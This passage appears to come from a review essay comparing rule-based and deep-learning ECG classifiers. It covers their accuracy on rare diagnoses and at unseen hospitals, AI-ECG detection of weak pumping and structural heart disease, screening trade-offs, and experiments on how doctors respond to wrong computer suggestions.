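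*Cardiac Pathologies Detection and Classification in 12-lead ECG*, by Smisek, Nemcova and colleagues, describes a rule-based program that ranked one place above Bortolan and colleagues' network. It scored 0.435 on the validation set and 0.354 on the final test, where the network scored 0.298. For about half the diagnoses, Smisek and colleagues took the thresholds from medical definitions. For the rest, they used classification trees to choose measurements and thresholds from the training data. The trees make the program partly learned, but a person can still see which measurements and thresholds it used.

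A carefully built set of rules therefore beat a middling network but did not come close to the best ones. In *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the ranked entries and found that the top ten all used deep networks and that the winner scored 0.533 on the final test. On this evidence, using readable rules loses roughly a third of the achievable score, which is a better estimate of the loss than the gap between Bortolan and colleagues' two systems.

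### Rare diagnoses

Bortolan and colleagues' network had an F1 close to zero on three diagnoses: bradycardia (a slow heart rate), pacing rhythm (in which an implanted pacemaker drives the heart), and right axis deviation (in which the average direction of activation through the ventricles is shifted to the right). They attribute this to the small number of training examples.

The table compares their network with Smisek and colleagues' rules on the validation set. The last column gives the average for the ten highest-scoring entries, as reported by Zhao, Murphy and colleagues, who finished second, in *Analysis of an adaptive lead weighted ResNet for multiclass classification of 12-lead ECGs* (2021).

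| Diagnosis | Training recordings | Validation recordings | F1, Bortolan's network | F1, Smisek's rules | F1, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradycardia | 288 | 1 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Pacing rhythm | 299 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Atrial flutter | 314 | 109 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Right axis deviation | 427 | 38 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| First-degree AV block | 2,394 | 552 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
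| Sinus tachycardia | 2,402 | 648 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Abnormal T wave | 4,673 | 1,119 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

We can learn almost nothing from the figures for bradycardia and pacing, because the validation set had only three such recordings. A program that found the one case of bradycardia and raised nine false alarms among the other 6,629 recordings would have an F1 of just 0.18.

A program can detect bradycardia just by measuring the heart rate, but its score also depends on how the recordings were labelled. In the validation set, 860 recordings had the label "sinus bradycardia", a slow rhythm from the heart's normal pacemaker, and only one had the plain label "bradycardia". Bortolan and colleagues' rules report both diagnoses for any slow, regular rhythm. If they did so on all 860 recordings, their F1 for bradycardia would be about 0.002, although nearly all of those patients would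 have a slow heart rate. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem with their own heart-rate rule. It found most of the labelled cases, but most of its positive calls did not match the labels.

Smisek and colleagues' rule for pacing identifies it by the narrow spikes that a pacemaker leaves on the trace. The rule missed both paced cases in the validation set but had an F1 of 0.94 on a German collection with 296 paced cases. That score may be too high, because the collection was part of the public training data.

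Of the three, only right axis deviation has enough validation recordings for a rough comparison, and the rules did as well on it as the top ten. They did much worse than the top ten on atrial flutter, which is also rare, and on abnormal T waves, which are common. They came close on first-degree block and sinus tachycardia, which both have numerical definitions. How well the rules perform seems to depend more on a clear definition than on the number of examples. Smisek and colleagues similarly attribute their poor results for flutter and T waves to vague definitions.

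### At a hospital the programs had not seen

*A Wide and Deep Transformer Neural Network for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, by Natarajan, Chang and colleagues, describes the winning entry and gives the top three teams' scores on each part of the final test. The paper numbers the three sources instead of naming them, but only the order below reproduces the totals.

| Entry | China | Georgia | Unseen hospital | Whole test |
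|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues (1st) | 0.761 | 0.558 | 0.492 | 0.533 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2nd) | 0.845 | 0.639 | 0.412 | 0.520 |
| Zhu and colleagues (3rd) | 0.852 | 0.649 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Bortolan and colleagues' network (12th) | 0.452 | 0.421 | 0.205 | 0.298 |

Bortolan and colleagues' network scored less than half as much at the unseen hospital as in Georgia, but its average AUROC was about the same, at 0.810 there and 0.799 in Georgia. The network could apparently still rank the new recordings about as well as before, so the lower score may have come from its thresholds or from a different mix of diagnoses. If so, resetting the thresholds on a sample of local ECGs might have recovered part of the loss. This is only a guess, because the two averages may cover different diagnoses.

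We don't know how the team's rules would have done on the final test, because the team entered its network instead. A textbook threshold can't overfit to one hospital's recordings, which is a reason to expect rules to lose less of their score at a new hospital. The nearest evidence is Smisek and colleagues' program, whose score fell by 19% between the validation set and the final test. Bortolan and colleagues' network lost 30%, the second- and third-placed entries lost 23% and 25%, and the winner lost only 9%. Rules did fairly well by this measure, but the best result at the unseen hospital came from a network.

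Rules can also fail at a new hospital if its doctors use a different definition. Smisek and colleagues' program reports sinus bradycardia when the heart rate is below 60 beats a minute. Its F1 was 0.94 on the Georgia training recordings and 0.28 on the German ones. Smisek and colleagues explain that some of the databases use a cutoff of 60 and others use 50. This loss is easy to understand, and a hospital that prefers 50 can repair it by changing one number.

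Some labels were wrong. Zhao and colleagues showed two clinicians 100 recordings on which their network and the label disagreed about left axis deviation. One clinician was sure about 87 of them and rejected the label in 47; the other was sure about 91 and rejected it in 53. The two almost always agreed with each other. Wrong labels are bound to be more common where a good network disagrees with the label than in the data as a whole. Still, a rule that applied the textbook definition perfectly would have been marked wrong on the mislabelled recordings.

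### Networks with rules added

The winning entry, by Natarajan and colleagues, combined a network with 20 more traditional measurements, such as the lowest heart rate and the median RR interval. (Hong and colleagues report that none of the top ten used hand-made features, but Natarajan and colleagues list theirs.) The entry trailed its two closest rivals on the Chinese and Georgian recordings and won because of its results on the unseen hospital's recordings. Natarajan and colleagues do not report a version without the measurements, so it is unclear whether the measurements explain the win.

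They had picked the 20 features from more than 300 candidates by testing which ones best predicted the labels. The best predictor was the length of the recording, which depends on who made it and not on the patient's heart. They noticed this because recording length was a named feature, and they left it out so that the program would not learn a false association. A neural network can learn the same shortcut from a raw signal, for instance from the zeros that pad a short recording, and its developers might never notice.

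Two other teams used rules to correct a network's diagnoses. Zhu and colleagues' rule could only remove a diagnosis of bradycardia, which it did when fewer than half of the intervals between beats were long enough. This raised their score from 0.305 to 0.319 on recordings from an outside competition. Singstad and Tronstad, in *Convolutional Neural Network and Rule-Based Algorithms for classifying 12-lead ECGs*, let rules for eight diagnoses override the network whenever their results differed. This lowered the score on their own held-out recordings from 0.409 to 0.348. The combined system scored 0.377 on the Challenge's hidden data, but the same network without rules failed to run there, so we can't tell whether the rules helped.

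### Checking the rules against a textbook

Bortolan and colleagues printed their rules, so anyone with a cardiology textbook can check them for mistakes without ECG data. Several rules look wrong at first sight, and the paper's definitions resolve only some of the doubts.

One rule labels an ECG as first-degree block when the PR interval is longer than 130 ms, although the usual limit is 200 ms. A healthy adult's PR interval is typically around 160 ms, so the rule would find the block in most healthy people. However, the paper doesn't define how the program measures the interval, and it describes finding the P wave by its peak. If the measurement starts at the peak, 130 ms corresponds to roughly 180 ms from the start of the wave, which is strict but not absurd. But the starting point doesn't explain why another rule applies the label "long PR interval" above 110 ms. Smisek and colleagues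 treat the two labels as the same condition, so both should have the same limit wherever the measurement starts.

The 340 ms limit for a long QT interval is harder to defend, because a healthy adult's QT interval is often around 400 ms. The program presumably measures the whole interval, since it locates the end of the T wave.

The rule for early atrial beats uses the standard deviation of the RR intervals, a measure of how irregular the rhythm is. The program gives this diagnosis a score of 0.7 if the value is between 35 and 46 ms, and a score of 1 if it is above "0.46 ms". With samples 2 ms apart, practically every recording would exceed 0.46 ms. The program would then almost never report a normal rhythm, because the rule for a normal rhythm requires the absence of early atrial beats. It could hardly have scored 0.325 that way, so it probably used 46 ms, which would make "0.46 ms" a misprint.

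Left anterior fascicular block is a failure in one branch of the left ventricle's conduction system. It turns the axis to the left, usually to between −45 and −90 degrees, but the printed rule also accepts right axis deviation. The paper defines right axis deviation as 90 to 180 degrees, so the rule is wrong as printed. The error probably comes from the team's earlier conference paper, *Rule-Based Method and Deep Learning Networks for Automatic Classification of ECG*, which defined "right axis deviation" as 180 to −44 degrees, a range that includes the axis expected in this block. The team seems to have corrected the range later without revising the rule that depended on it.

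A more damaging fault appears only when one rule's result triggers another. Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation, with a very irregular rhythm and no early ventricular beats. The irregularity triggers the rule for early atrial beats, which then triggers the rule for sinus arrhythmia, a variation in the rate of the heart's normal pacemaker. That pacemaker cannot be in control during fibrillation. The program also correctly reports fibrillation, but it has now given three diagnoses where the label has one, so under the Challenge's rules it scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, instead of 1. One more line, blocking sinus arrhythmia when the program finds fibrillation, would remove the contradiction, and Smisek and colleagues' program has such a line.

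The retrained GoogLeNet has no such lines to correct. But the audit of the rules covers only the printed text. The conference paper and the journal article give different ranges for the axis and report the same validation score of 0.325, so a reader can't tell which ranges the program used. A hospital would have to audit the code it runs.

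## Heart conditions that ECG rules do not describe: weak pumping and structural disease

Cardiologists make the diagnoses in the 2020 Challenge from the trace, and textbooks give criteria for most of them. Written rules lose the most coverage on conditions such as a leaking heart valve, because nobody has described its effect on the ECG well enough to write a rule like "PR above 200 ms". Even without that description, developers can collect patients who had both an ECG and an ultrasound scan of the heart, label each ECG with the result of the scan, and train a network to predict the label.

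An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, shows the heart's walls and valves in motion. It also gives the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and pumps out 72 ml has an ejection fraction of 60%, which is healthy. A weak, stretched one might hold 200 ml and pump out 60 ml, or 30%. Patients with weak pumping often feel nothing at first, and early treatment can slow the decline. The broader term "structural heart disease" covers weak pumping, diseased valves, thickened walls, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs and fluid around the heart.

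Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, date the start of the field to 2019, when Zachi Attia and colleagues trained a network on more than 44,000 patients. The network detected ejection fractions of 35% or less, which cardiologists could not do reliably from an ECG, and its AUROC was 0.93.

### Five measurements against a deep network

Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, asked whether the task requires a deep network. They paired 40,994 ECGs from Stanford with echocardiograms made within two weeks, and used about half of the pairs for training. The test set had one ECG from each of 11,518 other patients, 9.7% of whom had an ejection fraction below 35%.

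Their network worked from the raw signal and had 159,153 fitted parameters. The simpler models used up to 555 measurements that a Philips program had taken from each ECG. The researchers also cut the list to five measurements that a doctor can read off the trace. They tested the models they could on patients from Columbia University's medical centre and on the UK Biobank, a research collection of mostly healthy British volunteers. The table gives the AUROC of each model.

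| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, raw signal | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Decision trees, 555 measurements | 0.92 | – | – |
| Weighted sum, 555 measurements | 0.90 | – | – |
| Decision trees, 5 measurements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Weighted sum, 5 measurements | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Height of one T wave | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The single T wave is the one in lead aVR, which views the heart from the right shoulder. It normally points down, and a shallow or upright one suggests a weak heart. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that doctors often ignore this lead. The width of the QRS complex in chest lead V3 and the QT interval corrected for heart rate each reached 0.75 alone. The depth of that complex reached 0.70 and the heart rate 0.63.

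The five-measurement sum has six fitted numbers, a weight for each measurement and a constant:

s = −9.10 + (weight₁ × measurement₁) + … + (weight₅ × measurement₅)

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here are the published weights applied to two invented patients.

| Measurement | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Added to B's score compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T wave in aVR (microvolts) | 0.00369 | −250 | 50 | 1.11 |
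| Width of QRS in V3 (ms) | 0.0203 | 90 | 140 | 1.02 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 0.0197 | 70 | 95 | 0.49 |
| Lowest point of QRS in V3 (microvolts) | −0.000476 | −1,000 | −2,000 | 0.48 |
| Corrected QT interval (ms) | 0.00673 | 420 | 480 | 0.40 |

Patient A's probability of a low ejection fraction is about 3%, and patient B's is about 50%. A doctor can see that the T wave and the wide QRS complex account for most of the difference. If patient B has a fever, the doctor can also discount the part that comes from the fast heart rate. The doctor can't make that adjustment to the deep network's score, because it isn't broken down by feature.

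### How much accuracy the readable model gave up

If we repeatedly pick one Stanford patient with a weak heart and one without, the deep network ranks the wrong patient higher in about 6 pairs out of 100, and the five-measurement sum does so in about 14. The sum makes more than twice as many mistakes, so the abstract's phrase "nearly as well" seems generous for the smallest model. The phrase fits the 555-measurement trees better, since they misranked about 8 pairs in 100 and the difference from the network was not statistically significant. But nobody can follow 6,350 cutoffs spread over 50 trees, so getting most of the accuracy back required giving up most of the readability.

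The small model is still useful. In about 2,100 patients who also had an NT-proBNP blood test, which doctors already use to screen for heart failure, the model scored 0.79 and the blood test scored 0.77.

Hughes and colleagues also conclude that simple models carry over better to other hospitals, but their evidence for this is limited. At Columbia, the scores of the network and the five-measurement sum each fell by 0.06, and the network stayed well ahead. The claim rests on the UK Biobank, where the network fell to 0.72 (the paper's text gives 0.74) while the sum barely changed. Only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the ECG machines processed the signal differently, but they looked for such a difference and could not find it, even after trying eight ways of preparing the recordings and reporting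 the best result.

The 555-measurement models could not be tested at the other sites, because the General Electric machines there did not supply all the measurements. Such models can be used only with machines that supply the full list.

The five weights are readable, but they were learned from the same echocardiogram labels as the network's, not written by a cardiologist. At least for this condition, rules had lacked a large set of labeled ECGs, and once researchers had one, they could write down a fair part of what it contained. That may not hold for other conditions. Hughes and colleagues note that models built on measurements have done far worse than deep networks at detecting past or future atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm.

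### Structural disease in general

The best-known network for structural disease is EchoNext, from Columbia and the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, published in *Nature* in 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.852 in the health system where it was developed and between 0.78 and 0.80 in others. The FDA has since cleared it for six kinds of structural disease.

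In Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, Pierre Elias, who led the work on the neural network EchoNext, recalls that medical schools taught that an ECG could not show structural disease. When the developers compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists on 3,200 ECG readings, the network was right 77% of the time and the cardiologists 64%. Both figures are higher than that teaching would suggest, but too low for diagnosis.

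*Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025) describes PRESENT-SHD, which reads a picture of the ECG, including a smartphone photograph of a printout. Its developers used 261,228 ECGs from Yale New Haven Hospital. They trained separate networks for individual conditions and combined the outputs with decision trees. The AUROC was 0.886 at Yale and 0.854 to 0.900 at four other American hospitals. PRESENT-SHD defines structural disease more narrowly than EchoNext does, so its higher AUROCs do not show that it is the better program.

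Otabor and colleagues tested a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. It scored 0.790, against 0.820 on its own test set. Of the eleven conditions it reports separately, it did best on weakness of the right ventricle (0.837) and worst on thickened walls of the left ventricle (0.679). Thickened walls, or hypertrophy, are the only one of these conditions for which cardiologists have long had written ECG criteria. In the European comparison of 1991, both programs and cardiologists often missed hypertrophy too. The existence of written criteria for a condition therefore doesn't show that an ECG is a good way to detect it.

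### Adding up named findings

A doctor learns little from the output "structural heart disease, 0.7" alone. In *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to provide more information by using familiar diagnoses as an intermediate step between the ECG signal and the prediction.

They started with a foundation model, a network that other researchers had trained on a large stock of unlabelled ECGs so that people could adapt it to many tasks. They adapted it to score each ECG from 0 to 1 for 71 conventional findings, such as atrial fibrillation or an old inferior infarction. An additive model then turned those scores into a prediction:

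log-odds of structural disease = ν + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₇z₇ + f₁(p₁) + … + f₇₁(p₇₁)

Here ν is a constant, and z₁ to z₇ are age, sex and five routine measurements, each multiplied by a fitted weight γ. The scores for the 71 findings are p₁ to p₇₁. Each score has its own fitted curve f, which converts it into points for or against disease. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability.

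As an invented example, suppose everything else about a patient adds up to −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. If the curve for atrial fibrillation then adds 0.8 and the curve for left ventricular hypertrophy adds 0.5, the total is 0.3 and the probability 57%. The atrial fibrillation score contributes the same 0.8 whatever the other scores are. This makes it easy to see how much each finding contributes, but the model cannot represent an effect that appears only when two findings occur together. The four curves that Zhou and colleagues print, for inferior infarction, minor T-wave changes, atrial fibrillation and hypertrophy, mostly rise with the score, as a cardiologist would expect.

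They compared the model with EchoNext-Mini on the latter's own test set of 5,442 patients:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and routine measurements only | 0.748 |
| The same plus 71 findings, straight lines | 0.808 |
| EchoNext-Mini, end to end | 0.820 |
| The same plus 71 findings, curves | 0.828 |

The confidence intervals of the last two overlap. With 30% of the training data, the additive model still scored 0.821.

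The foundation model was trained on broader data than EchoNext-Mini, so comparing them doesn't establish that readability leaves performance unchanged. The foundation model was trained on ECGs from collections of about 390,000 recordings, and then on some of the 21,837 labelled ones in a German set. EchoNext-Mini was trained on data from a single centre. A fairer test would train the same foundation model directly on the structural labels and check whether predicting them through the 71 findings reduces performance. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test, but they do show that a model of this form can match a respectable end-to-end network.

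### Whether the inputs are readable

Clinicians can see how the additive model sums its 78 inputs, but a network computes 71 of them. When the score for inferior infarction is 0.95, a cardiologist can look for Q waves in the inferior leads and dispute the score if there are none. But most scores on most ECGs are presumably low, and no cardiologist can tell from a trace whether incomplete left bundle branch block should score 0.04 or 0.12, even though the additive model can treat those two scores quite differently.

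Such scores may contain more information than their names suggest. In a companion paper, *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) fed the same 71 scores to boosted decision trees to detect ejection fractions of 45% or less. The trees reached an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.852 for EchoNext-Mini on the same patients. Three of the most influential scores, for a normal ECG (reversed), incomplete left bundle branch block and one kind of injury to the heart wall, reached AUROCs between 0.753 and 0.810 on their own, with no further training.

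For incomplete left bundle branch block, that AUROC is higher than the presence or absence of the block alone could produce. If a yes-or-no sign appeared in 10% of weak hearts and in no others, its AUROC would be only 0.55. To reach 0.75, it would have to appear in half of all weak hearts. Incomplete block is uncommon, and even the complete form appeared in under 5% of Hughes and colleagues' test patients. So the network's score must also rank patients who don't have the block, using something in the trace that resembles it or occurs with it. This improves accuracy, but it also makes "incomplete left bundle branch block" only a loose label for what the network measured.

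The network was also not especially good at naming findings. On the German recordings, its average AUROC across the 71 findings was 0.945, but its average F1 was 0.38. Zhou and colleagues reply that their method needs only the ranking, not a yes-or-no answer. This is a fair defence of the prediction but a weaker one of the explanation, because a doctor will read the name of a finding as a yes-or-no answer.

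A doctor can check each of the five measurements in Hughes and colleagues' small model with a ruler, so they avoid this problem. But the measurements depend on the machine, and large differences between manufacturers were part of the reason Zhou and colleagues chose network scores.

### Checking by a second test

A doctor can confirm or rule out first-degree block by measuring the PR interval. None of these models, readable or not, allows the same kind of check. Even after confirming that every measurement in the five-measurement sum is correct, the doctor still has to order an echocardiogram to find out the ejection fraction.

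Elias thinks that is how it should work. He says EchoNext uses a cheap test to decide who needs the expensive one, and he compares its aim to that of mammograms and colonoscopies. A doctor who sends a flagged patient for a harmless and fairly definitive scan doesn't need to know why the network flagged the patient. Looking at the trace may even make the decision worse. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* reports that cardiologists who could see EchoNext's output had an accuracy of 69%, 8 percentage points lower than EchoNext alone.

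*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, in which 120 primary care teams either received a network's results or worked as usual. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure.

| | Usual care (%) | With the network's results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed ejection fraction of 50% or less, all patients | 1.6 | 2.1 |
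| The same, patients flagged by the network | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 38.1 | 49.6 |

Per 1,000 patients, that is five more diagnoses for about ten more scans, and the difference in scans could be due to chance. Few screening programmes look that efficient. The trial did not show that the patients lived longer or felt better, and Shaulian and colleagues consider those outcomes and the cost-effectiveness unsettled.

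A 45-year-old man came to an emergency department in Queens, short of breath after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext had flagged his ECG as part of a trial. A follow-up echocardiogram showed advanced disease of the heart muscle, and six months later he had a transplant. NewYork-Presbyterian, which reported this case, has invested in the company that Elias founded to sell EchoNext.

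### False alarms, and the patients nobody scans

Relying on the scan is harder to justify when the disease is rarer. PRESENT-SHD's developers also tested the model on 3,014 people from a Brazilian population study, of whom 3% had structural disease. The model found 88% of the cases and correctly cleared 62% of the other people. Among 1,000 such people, it would flag about 26 of the 30 with disease and about 370 of the 970 without, so about 14 people without the disease would go through a scan and some worry for every patient found. Medicare pays about $136 for each AI reading of an ECG, according to *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026). At that price, the readings alone would cost about $5,000 per case found.

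EchoNext's figures look much better. Its developers ran it silently on nearly 85,000 hospital patients who had never had an echocardiogram, and it flagged 9% of them. Over the next year, 55% of the flagged patients had a scan for other reasons, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed disease. Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning the remaining flagged patients would have found about 2,000 more cases if they had disease at the same rate. Their rate was probably lower, because doctors had already chosen the patients who seemed ill for scans.

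A normal scan doesn't always prove the network wrong. Shaulian and colleagues report that patients whom Attia's network flagged despite a healthy ejection fraction were more likely to develop a weak heart later. Some false alarms may therefore be early warnings. But a doctor can't tell which ones, and a developer could use the same argument to excuse any false alarm.

A more serious weakness is that the second test can catch the network's mistakes only in patients who get it. In EAGLE, half of the flagged patients had no echocardiogram, and the network's result gives doctors no reason to scan a patient it wrongly clears. How much this matters depends on the use. EchoNext's developers distinguish a safety net, which prompts scans that nobody would otherwise have ordered, from a gatekeeper, which helps decide whether a patient gets a scan at all. Missing a patient is worse with a gatekeeper,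 because the patient may then lose the scan that would have exposed the mistake. With a safety net, the patient is no worse off than before, unless the doctor takes the lack of an alert as reassurance. In Otabor and colleagues' data, scanning the 30% of patients with the highest scores would find half of all the disease and leave the other half undetected among the patients still waiting.

A deep network that detects these conditions might rely on a hidden shortcut, such as some trace of the machine or the hospital, much as recording length predicted the labels in the 2020 Challenge. If that trace is missing at a new site, the network may start to miss patients, and nothing on their ECGs will look wrong to a clinician.

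EchoNext-Mini's probabilities can also be misleading. It gave the Boston patients an average probability of 39% for fluid around the heart, but only 0.6% of them had it. The same fault appeared in the developers' own test set, so it came from the model. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected it for most of the conditions with a formula that uses only the published training data. But a doctor who saw the uncorrected probability would have had no reason to doubt it.

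Doctors can at least use the trace to recognise some patients on whom a network is less reliable. Shaulian and colleagues cite a European study in which a network for detecting weak pumping did worse on patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex, all of which are visible on the trace. The failure that Hughes and colleagues found in the UK Biobank had no such visible sign. They could detect it because every volunteer in their sample had a heart scan, whatever the ECG showed. A hospital that scans only the patients its network flags would have missed it.

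## How doctors respond to a computer's ECG diagnosis

A diagnosis that doctors can check against the trace helps the patient only if they do check it and trust their own reading when it differs from the computer's. Researchers have tested whether doctors do this by deliberately giving them wrong suggestions and counting how many they accept.

In most of these experiments, the researchers made up the suggestions instead of having a program read the ECG. We can use the results to judge whether doctors do better with several explicit alternatives, like the two diagnoses KARDIO reported for one ECG, than with a single answer. But a rule-based program and a neural network could have printed the same suggestions, so we can't compare the two technologies this way.

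### One suggestion or four

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, reports an experiment with 30 fellows (doctors training in a specialty) at a Czech university hospital. Fifteen were training in cardiology and fifteen in other fields, such as oncology and gastroenterology. All had regular duties in the emergency department. Each fellow read the same 100 paper ECGs three times, at four-week intervals, for a total of 9,000 readings.

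In one phase, the fellows had no suggestion and wrote their own diagnosis. In another, they saw one suggestion per ECG, which was wrong for half of the ECGs, and either confirmed it or wrote their own diagnosis. In the third, they saw four suggestions per ECG, exactly one of them right, and picked one. Half of the fellows did the first two phases in reverse order, but the phase with four suggestions always came last. The fellows received no feedback until the end.

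Two cardiologists graded every answer as correct, almost correct, incorrect, or dangerously incorrect. For one patient with a pacemaker, the correct answer was "atrial-triggered ventricular pacing". "Ventricular pacing" was almost correct, "atrial pacing" was incorrect, and "pacemaker dysfunction" was dangerously incorrect, presumably because it could lead to needless treatment.

When the computer's single suggested diagnosis was right, the cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the other fellows 87.5%. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows still agreed 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, although this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

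The paper plots the accuracy in each condition without printing the numbers, but we can estimate them from its odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. These odds were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one, 4.43 times as high with four suggestions and 10.87 times as high with a single right one. The team's earlier study of unaided reading, *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2015), provides a starting point for the estimate. It also used 100 ECGs. Its 15 cardiology fellows gave fully correct answers 48.9% of the time, and its 14 other participants did so 35.9% of the time.

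| Suggestion | Cardiology fellows, estimated % correct | Other fellows, estimated % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 36 |
| One, wrong | 41 | 29 |
| Four, one of them right | 75 | 64 |
| One, right | 88 | 81 |

These estimates are rough because they assume that suggestions affected both groups equally, and because the odds ratios also adjust for confidence and experience, but they fit the team's other results. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same 9,000 readings and reported that accuracy "dropped by" 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are close to the table's gaps between a right and a wrong suggestion, 47 and 52 points. They are unlikely to be percentage points lost from unaided reading, because the second group's unaided accuracy was probably below 59%.

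### How much harm a wrong suggestion did

By these estimates, a wrong suggestion lowered the fellows' accuracy by only about seven or eight points compared with no suggestion. That drop is much smaller than the share of wrong suggestions they accepted. Many who accepted one would probably have misread the ECG anyway, so the suggestion often replaced one mistake with another.

A single suggestion therefore also helps these readers on average if it is right more than about one time in six. Real programs are right far more often. Kraik and colleagues found about 39% of automatic readings wrong in 526 patients, and at that error rate the cardiology fellows' accuracy would rise from 49% to about 70%. But only patients whose ECGs the program had read correctly would benefit, and the others would be worse off than with no program. The real accuracy could also be lower, since a program's own mistakes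 may occur on harder ECGs or be easier to believe than mistakes invented by a researcher.

The fellows may have been warier than doctors on a ward, because half of the single suggestions they saw were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that first gave readers some reason to trust the suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The advice was right on the first ten and wrong on 12 of the other 40. The review reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

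Novotny and colleagues attribute the effect of a wrong ECG suggestion to anchoring, in which the reader starts from the printed diagnosis and looks for evidence that fits it instead of surveying the whole trace. The study's procedure may also have contributed, because fellows only had to confirm a suggestion they agreed with but had to come up with a diagnosis and write it down if they disagreed.

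Confidence gave little warning of a mistake. The fellows rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after each reading. This table gives the average for readings that were correct:

| Suggestion | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 6.96 |
| One, right | 8.40 | 7.47 |
| One, wrong | 7.76 | 7.05 |

A cardiology fellow who correctly rejected a wrong suggestion was a little less sure than one who had seen no suggestion. The cardiology fellows were also more confident than the other readers when their answers were dangerously incorrect. The correlation between confidence and the quality of the answer was only about 0.2 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and it fell to 0.12 among cardiology fellows when the suggestion was wrong. Bond and colleagues tried to predict which readings were correct from the reader's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best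 model was right 64.67% of the time, 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital therefore could not use a doctor's stated confidence to decide which readings need a second look.

### Why four suggestions did better than none

Novotny and colleagues think that several suggestions keep readers from anchoring on one, because a reader who has to choose among four diagnoses compares them deliberately. They therefore recommend that ECG machines print more than one, and note in support that confidence matched accuracy best in the phase with four suggestions. That is true of the cardiology fellows, but their correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.23 with four suggestions and 0.21 with none, which is hardly a difference. Among the other fellows, it was lower with four suggestions (0.18) than with none (0.21).

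A simpler explanation is that the right answer was always on the list. A fellow who could not name a rhythm unprompted might still recognise its name, and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

The list also gave the fellows the exact wording of the correct answer. Someone who would have written "ventricular pacing" unaided, for example, might recognize "atrial-triggered ventricular pacing" in the list. In the earlier study, unaided cardiology fellows gave a correct or almost correct answer 70.1% of the time, and the other fellows 55.0%. If the fellows picked the right option in all those cases and guessed among the four options in the rest, the cardiology fellows would be right on 70.1 + 29.9 ÷ 4, or about 78%, of ECGs, and the others on about 66%. These figures are slightly higher than the 75% and 64% estimated above, so the fellows could have achieved those scores without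 reading the ECGs any more carefully.

Practice may also have helped. By the last phase the fellows had seen every ECG twice, and had seen the right diagnosis printed beside half of them. Novotny and colleagues concede that they can't rule out some self-training, but they note the four-week gaps and the lack of feedback. Practice probably mattered less than the list. The team could have estimated its effect, because half the fellows read the ECGs unaided first and the other half after the phase with one suggestion, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups.

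Researchers would need lists that sometimes omit the right diagnosis, as a real program's lists would, to separate these explanations. If readers still did well by rejecting all four options, that would be evidence that they were reading more carefully. Without such a test, the experiment supports printing alternatives only if the program usually lists the right diagnosis.

### A percentage beside the diagnosis

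Another way to discourage blind acceptance is to print how certain the program is. Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested this in *SPICED-ACS* (2019), an online survey of 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff. They read 36 ECGs and decided whether each one showed an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that raises the ST segment and needs treatment at once. Every ECG came with the same description of a sweating 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. Twelve showed a STEMI, twelve were normal and twelve were borderline.

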